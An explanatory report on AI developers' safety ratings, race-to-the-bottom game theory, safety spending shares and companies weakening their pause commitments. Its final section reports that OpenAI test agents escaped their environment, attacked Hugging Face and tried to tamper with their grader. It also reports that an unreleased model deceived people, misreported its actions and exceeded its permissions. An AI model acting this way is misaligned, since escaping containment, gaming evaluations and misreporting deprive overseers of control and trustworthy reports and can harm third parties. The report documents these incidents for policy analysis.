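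A reader who thinks the institute exaggerates the danger should discount the harsh overall grades and much of the existential safety domain. This matters most for Mistral, because reviewers faulted its leaders for playing down extreme risks. The order at the top would change very little, because Anthropic also led on governance and current harms. Endorsing the statement can't have helped a company's grades much. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but Z.ai received only a D for information sharing.

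### Companies without a published safety framework

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no public safety framework. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- in that domain, partly because both have dedicated safety teams, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Chinese companies are hard to compare with the others because they work under different rules. Chinese law requires them to file their algorithms with regulators, assess security before releasing a model and label AI-generated content. They have less reason to publish voluntary promises, and the institute admits that it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to keep its own promises or to follow draft government standards. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law, but it also counted reports to a G7 transparency scheme, while noting that the Chinese companies come from outside the G7.

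The low marks for frameworks still seem mostly fair. According to the institute's summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most serious risks of advanced models, so a Chinese company that does only what the law requires may have no plan for them. One reviewer called this reliance on the government "complete passivity". The law does give Chinese companies an advantage on labelling. All three must mark their models' text as AI-generated, while the institute found no such marking by Anthropic.

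Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers can build whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. One of the index's indicators does cover whether users can remove a model's safeguards, which is easy with open weights. But the index also gives open-weight developers credit for letting customers run models privately, and Z.ai, which also releases its models' weights, scored well above Mistral. Mistral's model came last on all four safety benchmarks, which the company didn't address in its reply.

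Mistral may also have a framework that the public can't see. It has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but doesn't require them to publish those frameworks.

### How other ratings compare

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies only on their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score only 54%.

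SaferAI's method is easier to check than the institute's, because the team published the weights, along with a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. But the method takes each framework at face value, so a company could define a danger threshold clearly, set it far too high and still score well. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the document that would have contained them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

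AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on their preparations for extreme risks. The best score for safety research was 70%, but no company scored more than 8% on preparing for models that might secretly work against their developers, or more than 5% on protecting its models from the most capable hackers. Stein-Perlman set the weights himself and stopped updating the site in September 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were better than any substitute.

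The three ratings agree least about Google DeepMind and Meta:

| Rating | What it examines | Who sets the weights | Google DeepMind | Meta | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Policies, tests, research, incidents | Each reviewer | 2.01 | 1.32 | July 2026 |
| SaferAI | Safety frameworks only | SaferAI, published | 20% | 21% | July 2026 (scores shown are from 2025) |
| AI Lab Watch | Preparation for extreme risks | Stein-Perlman | 20% | 5% | September 2025 |

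Stelling and colleagues explain that Google's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, while Meta's gives more detail on how harm could happen and on monitoring after release. Google does much better when raters also count published safety research and model documentation. So their order depends on whether the rater cares more about firm promises or work already done. The one-point gap in SaferAI's scores is too small to mean much.

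The ratings share some evidence, so their agreement confirms less than it seems to. The institute built its safety framework indicators on SaferAI's and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. All three put Anthropic near the top, partly on the basis of the same documents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, may offer a more independent check. They assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 and found that the companies followed recommended practices to varying degrees, according to eWeek.

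### Why are the leaders on safety also among the strongest?

Among the eight companies in both the AI Safety Index and Epoch AI's September 2026 capability scores, the same three rank highest on safety and capability, in the same order. The rankings differ below the top three. Meta ranks fourth on safety but tied for sixth on capability, and Z.ai ranks fifth on safety but last on capability. The index leaves out Moonshot, which ranked third on capability in Epoch's full list, because the institute chose its companies in April, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

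Capability alone can't explain the safety scores. Google's best model was less than a point ahead of Alibaba's on Epoch's index, a gap of about two weeks of normal progress, but Google's safety score was more than twice Alibaba's.

Money and staff are a more likely explanation. Testing for dangerous capabilities, paying outside evaluators and publishing safety research all cost a lot. Among the five American companies, the three that used the most compute at the end of 2025 were also the top three on safety, and Meta and xAI came fourth and fifth in both rankings, though five companies are too few to prove much.

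Another possible explanation is that the founders of some leading companies believed early on that AGI was near and dangerous. That belief could lead a company both to build powerful models and to take precautions. Anthropic introduced the first safety framework in 2023, well before any law required one. But the belief doesn't always lead to precautions. Elon Musk backed a 2024 California bill on AI safety, and the reviewers still found a wide gap between his statements and xAI's conduct.

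Part of the match may arise because the index rewards publication, and companies with large research staffs have more to publish. SaferAI stopped counting research papers and model documentation after its first edition, partly because larger companies publish more. Anthropic and OpenAI still came first and second, so publication volume can't be the whole explanation.

### Have the ratings changed what companies do?

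The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies now answer it, though there was almost no interest at first.

Survey participation has grown since the early editions but may have levelled off. Five of eight companies answered in December 2025, and five of nine in 2026. Answering a survey that counts towards the grade is a small step compared with changing how a company tests its models.

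Published safety frameworks are better evidence of change, but the index probably didn't cause most of them. Anthropic published its framework more than a year before the first index came out. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, six months before the first index, other companies promised to publish theirs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with frameworks. Seven of them, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, don't appear in the index's 2025 or 2026 editions.

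Law is a stronger explanation for the recent updates. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Under California's SB 53, which requires publication of frameworks, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines.

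DeepSeek and Z.ai offer a rough test of whether the index alone can change what companies do. Chinese law doesn't require either company to publish a framework, and both have received poor grades since at least July 2025. By June 2026 neither had published one.

Meta is the best evidence that the index has some influence, since its new framework and higher grade came within months of a poor result. But California's law had also come into force that January, and Meta had new leaders. Across the eight companies graded in both December and July, one grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. Over the same period, leading developers weakened their promises to pause development despite pressure from the ratings.

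## Why might competition lower spending on safety?

Poor ratings give a developer some reason to spend more on safety, but competition can give it reason to spend less. Staff and compute used to test one model aren't available to make the next one more capable, and delaying a release for safety work gives rivals time to get ahead. Researchers have built mathematical models of this conflict that show when a developer that fears a disaster would still risk one. These models rest on assumptions, so they can't show how often real developers take that risk.

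### The basic race model

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), presents the best-known model. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

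A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team loses by coming second, so it would be high in a winner-takes-all market even if the companies didn't dislike each other.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It has two options:

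- **Undercut the leader.** It wins, and its AI is safe with a probability just under s − d, so this option is worth almost s − d.
- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the second team values that outcome at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

The second team stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

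| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the second row, a leader that kept its safety at 0.5 would lose, because the second team could win with safety of almost 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. If the leader lowered its safety to 0.2, both options would be worth 0.1 to the second team, so it would gain nothing by lowering its own safety to win.

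The leader always wins this race, but when its lead is small, it accepts a very high chance of disaster because of what the second team would do if the leader were more careful. A bigger lead or less enmity between the teams therefore makes the leader safer.

One unit of capability equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody has measured that advantage for real developers, so a lead in index points can't be converted into a value of d.

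### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill counts for more than skipping precautions. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
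|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. But it can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

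Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety, and two teams that know they are close have a reason to undercut each other on safety even if both are strong. Knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the third row of the table, but less dangerous in the fourth, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

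When a public leaderboard shows two developers almost level, both can see that a small cut in precautions might decide first place. Leads on the main indexes have been narrow. An inaccurate ranking could also do harm. With enmity set at 0.5, a leader that was 0.4 ahead but believed it was only 0.1 ahead would hold its safety at 0.2 instead of 0.8.

Any one leaderboard probably has a small effect, because developers can buy and test their rivals' released models themselves. Rankings may matter more by making first place valuable. If customers and investors care who ranks first, developers lose more by coming second, which in this model means higher enmity.

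### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It models two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the race has the same structure. If one state's score is k higher than the other's, it wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As m grows, the outcome approaches that of the 2013 model.

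More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a company's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, making everyone's capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. At that level, a company with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races public information is safer, because close rivals gain little by undercutting each other on safety and rivals who are far apart compete less.

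Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information about a rival's progress can calm a race or intensify it. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate public information might have made that race calmer. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the United States learned that it was slightly behind in a close race, and the US government gave its own delayed satellite programme new priority. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they show that both effects are possible but not which is more common.

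For AI, the answer depends on how much a small lead matters. The top score on Epoch's index has passed between developers several times, and none has pulled permanently ahead, which suggests that small leads haven't mattered very much so far. If so, accurate rankings would do more good than harm. But a close ranking could make a developer less careful if it expects the first company to automate its research to become impossible to catch, because it would then see even a small lead as very important.

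Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. Frontier AI looks more like this version, since several developers train and release powerful models and any of them could cause harm.

### The developer that is behind

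In the 2013 model, the second team affects the leader only through what it might do. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives the trailing side more freedom. Two states learn about a risky technology over time and can wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A capable state that is close behind a bitter enemy uses it despite the risk, and the danger to both falls if that state draws level. A tie can therefore be safer than a narrow gap, a result that is impossible in the 2013 model.

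They also found that making a technology safer can lead states to use riskier versions of it, which cancels some or all of the benefit. A new safety technique might similarly encourage AI developers to train or release models they would otherwise have held back.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave when they are behind. Its 338 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

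Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Participants who faced a 90% maximum risk were no safer than those who faced 60%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, participants chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer's mistakes could hurt its rivals and everyone else.

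### Can developers hold back without being forced to?

In the basic model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can speed up or slow down at any time and react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

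When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, it isn't stable for both to race at full speed, because each firm would do better by slowing down even if the other didn't. In between, it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Concern for their own profits can be enough to make firms hold back.

Secrecy makes it harder to keep an understanding to go slowly. If a firm can build stronger models for months before its rival notices, it can gain a large lead by breaking the understanding. In the 2013 model, teams use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win, but here firms can also use it to check on each other and respond. Public rankings are poorly suited to this because they mostly cover released models. Regular, credible scores for internal models would help more. In a related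 model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

Restraint also depends on whether one developer's caution makes the world safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the catastrophe as a loss that every competitor shares. A developer that waits could still suffer it because of a rival, so the danger doesn't affect its decision to wait or go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a pause gives safety research time to catch up, so caution benefits even a selfish firm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could also lead two states to pause work on superintelligence, depending on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage and how much harm losing control of it would do.

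Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that adding firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each would expect to lose from achieving AGI. Leaving the race wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and call for regulation while spending billions to build it. The researchers told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that if one company could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too.

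Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about commitments by one company. Gan models three laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months under competition, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much compute each laboratory gives to research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

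These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research. He then worked out how strongly they must care about winning to behave that way. The model therefore can't show that laboratories do race this hard, and it is more useful for explaining why they would. At the assumed speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience for profit and bearing only part of the harm it causes would lead a laboratory to refuse such a delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than about 0.75 points, so the wish to beat rivals has to account for the rest.

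Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about making models more capable. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Publishing test scores would not have this effect, because it shows who is ahead without removing the lead. Gan notes that, in practice, open releases come late, leave some research out and also reach foreign rivals.

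### When would regulation help?

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when rules improve on what developers would choose for themselves. In their model, developers that ignore safety work s times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability p.

If the prize is close and large, and all the companies are unsafe, they reach it s times sooner but only with probability 1 − p. The group is therefore better off with everyone being safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

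The condition for developers to choose safety is stricter. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by s(1 − p). Across the two cases, the safe developer's total is 1/2 and the unsafe developer's is 3/2 × s(1 − p), so safety does better on average only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

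For unsafe developers that are 1.5 times as fast, this gives three zones:

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Best for the group | What developers tend to choose | Effect of safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful, because they delay the benefits |

Rules help when the danger is serious but not so serious that developers would avoid it on their own. When the prize is far away, careful developers do better because the smaller gains along the way matter more than finishing first.

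The last row is the most doubtful for AGI. The welfare calculation averages the developers' payoffs. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when the developers shared the damage, but a catastrophe would also harm people outside the race. Few of those people would accept a 30% chance of disaster to get the prize sooner.

### Reasons competition might raise safety spending

Nearly all of these models assume that safety work slows developers down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) treats this as an open question. In its model, developers split their compute between safety and performance, and a parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a heavy "safety tax", but θ can also be zero or negative, for example when customers won't buy a product unless it is safe, as with self-driving cars.

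Whether cheaper compute makes AI safer depends on the size of this tax, θ. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and a developer doubles the compute for both. Safety then rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 but falls by 29% if θ is 2, because the more capable model is so much harder to make safe.

Jensen and colleagues also found that under a heavy safety tax, it is better to give extra compute to the stronger developer, because giving it to the weaker one creates a closer and more dangerous race. Under a light tax, it is better to give it to the weaker one. Helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes the outcome safer, but helping one that is only a little more careful often makes it more dangerous.

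Customers, courts and regulators can all give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, points out that buyers pay more for products they trust, and that accidents damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet regulation and liability help keep them from cutting safety to get there. Being first isn't always an advantage, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

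Askell and colleagues still thought these incentives were weaker for AI than for other products. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and developers may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company also can't pay compensation for a catastrophe larger than its value, so it has little financial reason to worry about the worst cases. They concluded that developers face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by being less careful.

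They argue that cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another and all gain a lot from it. It also helps if a developer loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being careless while others cooperate, and if everyone loses heavily when nobody cooperates. These conditions can change. Outside inspection could build trust, for example, and a common rule would keep careful developers from falling behind.

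Anthropic has argued that a leading company can also improve its rivals' behaviour by example, which it calls a "race to the top". When it published its safety framework in 2023, it hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies and that these would become industry standards or law. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that the framework had influenced other companies, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar ones within months. The framework also led Anthropic's own staff to build better safeguards. It did less to create agreement about the dangers, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

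The example was easy to follow, since a company can publish a framework without slowing down. Anthropic expects the safeguards for much more capable models to be far harder to put in place, and perhaps impossible for one company alone. Its current policy uses the same reasoning as the race models, warning that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic no longer promises to carry out by itself the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

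The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition produces some improvements. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and rivals have to match the fix. But the essay notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Competitive pressure can raise the average without making every developer safe, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

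### Which assumptions matter most?

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of safety. Customers notice when a model invents facts or deletes their files, so competition probably increases spending on those problems. They can't see whether a model would help someone build a weapon or might escape its developer's control. The race models fit those dangers better, because preventing them brings in little revenue and most of the harm would fall on others. Competition could therefore raise a developer's total safety budget while reducing the part that matters most for preventing catastrophes.

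The pressure to cut corners on safety also depends on how much second place is worth. It is worth a great deal today, since OpenAI still earns substantial revenue after being overtaken by Anthropic. That implies fairly low enmity and a weak reason to cut corners. The pressure will be much stronger if developers come to believe that the first to automate AI research will leave the rest behind for good, because second place will then look almost worthless. That belief could change their behaviour even if it is wrong.

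A developer's willingness to slow down also depends on whether rivals can check each other's most advanced work. If they can, slowing down is less risky, because the developer will see a rival speeding up in time to respond. Otherwise, it has to trust companies that would profit from deceiving it.

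## What has competition done to safety spending in practice?

The race models predict that developers will cut their precautions when they are close together. Testing this directly would require a yearly record of each developer's safety spending as its lead grew or shrank, which the leading developers don't publish. Analysts have a few snapshots of staff and compute, and a fuller record of how long developers tested models, what they promised and which releases they held back.

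### How much goes to safety?

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 Bloomberg column published in Mint, estimates how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to give figures, so Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

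Glass.ai counted generously, including bug hunters, fellows on temporary contracts and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". It could still miss anyone who doesn't describe their work in public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic added that safety work is spread across its main teams. That makes safety staff hard to count, because an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

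The only detailed figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which published it on 17 September 2026. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out. When compute helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so a looser definition of safety work would give a higher share.

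Another measure is how many research papers address safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six universities were about safety and reliability. That count includes papers on bias and other everyday faults, which a researcher worried about catastrophe might leave out.

| What analysts counted | Safety's share | What they included |
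|---|---|---|
| Staff at four developers, 2026 | About 3% | People whose public profiles suggest safety work |
| Anthropic's research compute, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Work mainly for safety |
| The part of that compute used by AI-run research | About 12% | Work mainly for safety |
| Papers from companies and universities, 2020 to 2025 | About 12% | Safety and reliability, broadly defined |

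None of these figures shows whether the share is rising or falling. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings daily, which could eventually help, but vague job titles cause the same problem there. The widely reported figures from Anthropic's stock market filing cover revenue, losses and commitments to buy compute, but include no separate figure for safety.

A small share can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and it reportedly uses only about a quarter of its capacity for paying customers. If the rest went to research and 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic was spending about $1.8 billion a year on safety compute. That is a rough estimate from a single week. Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling each year, so safety's share could halve in a year and the amount would still double. But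 the race models are about precautions relative to capability, so the share matters more than the amount.

Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the figures to shift if developers coordinated on pace, but it did not say by how much.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Within a year the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

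When Leike left, he said that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never received close to the promised 20%. The shortage began before the team's leaders left, so their departures can't have caused it.

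The pledge was also smaller than people often remember. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI's compute drew 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later, and a fifth of the first figure is about 2% of the second. The share would be somewhat higher if "secured" included chips that suppliers had not yet delivered. Even so, a developer that keeps a fixed promise while its compute grows tenfold will end up giving safety a small part of the total.

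After a series of security incidents in 2026, OpenAI said it would invest more in safeguards and alignment, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The article gives no amount. Without one, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its promise, though they could partly check the 20% pledge.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Outsiders can sometimes measure how much time a company gives to safety testing. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. By April 2025 OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days for some models, and some testers had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

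OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible, and many of the models it released in 2025 were updates of models that testers already knew. The drop from six months to one week therefore exaggerates how much less testing OpenAI did. But automation helps least with the slow work of finding abilities nobody thought to test for. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed the shorter tests on pressure to release quickly.

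Several developers also published their safety reports weeks after the models they described:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google defended its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the first version experimental, although the public could already use it. A late report suggests that a developer put the launch ahead of the paperwork, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests.

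This kind of delay should now be rarer, because California's SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model, though it sets no minimum testing time.

### Promises to pause

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or releasing a model if it reaches set danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. Such a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, usually because rivals are close. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the main Western developers promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

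Since then, three of them have made their promises depend on what others do:

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival's release may already have changed the risk to the world |
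| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: what it does may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures | Its measures protect society only if all relevant developers take them |
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind capability | February 2026: delay if it believes it leads and the risk of catastrophe is significant | If it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |

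Under its clause, OpenAI would relax a requirement only after confirming that the risk had changed, publicly announcing the adjustment and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made the largest change because its earlier promise was the firmest. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

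From the start, Meta's framework compared the company's models with what was already available. In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so the promise would not apply if a rival had already released a model offering the same help.

The Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, with some citing competitors. It wants Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes. One of its reviewers, Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the text of the frameworks, since OpenAI's clause still requires safeguards.

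Conditional promises are reasonable if one developer's pause achieves little while its rivals carry on. But if every developer's safeguards depend on its rivals', one careless release can loosen them all.

Anthropic's condition is also a problem because the company has to decide whether it is ahead. Its lead on Epoch's index on 1 September 2026 was too small to be certain. A promise that applies only to a clear leader would rarely have applied to anyone in the past two years. Anthropic may know more than the rankings show because it can see its own internal models, but it can't see its rivals'.

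### The models OpenAI held back

The strongest evidence against a simple race to the bottom comes from OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026.

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Most ran an unreleased research model. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning and slowing work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

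On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack skills. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

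OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but held back some smaller experiments, according to its own *path to astra*. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. At the usual rate of progress, four weeks adds about one point on Epoch's index, which is more than Anthropic's lead at the time, so OpenAI was taking a real but small risk.

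On 28 September, OpenAI went further and announced that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In tests, the model deceived people more than GPT-6 Astra did, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had weighed a trade-off and the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

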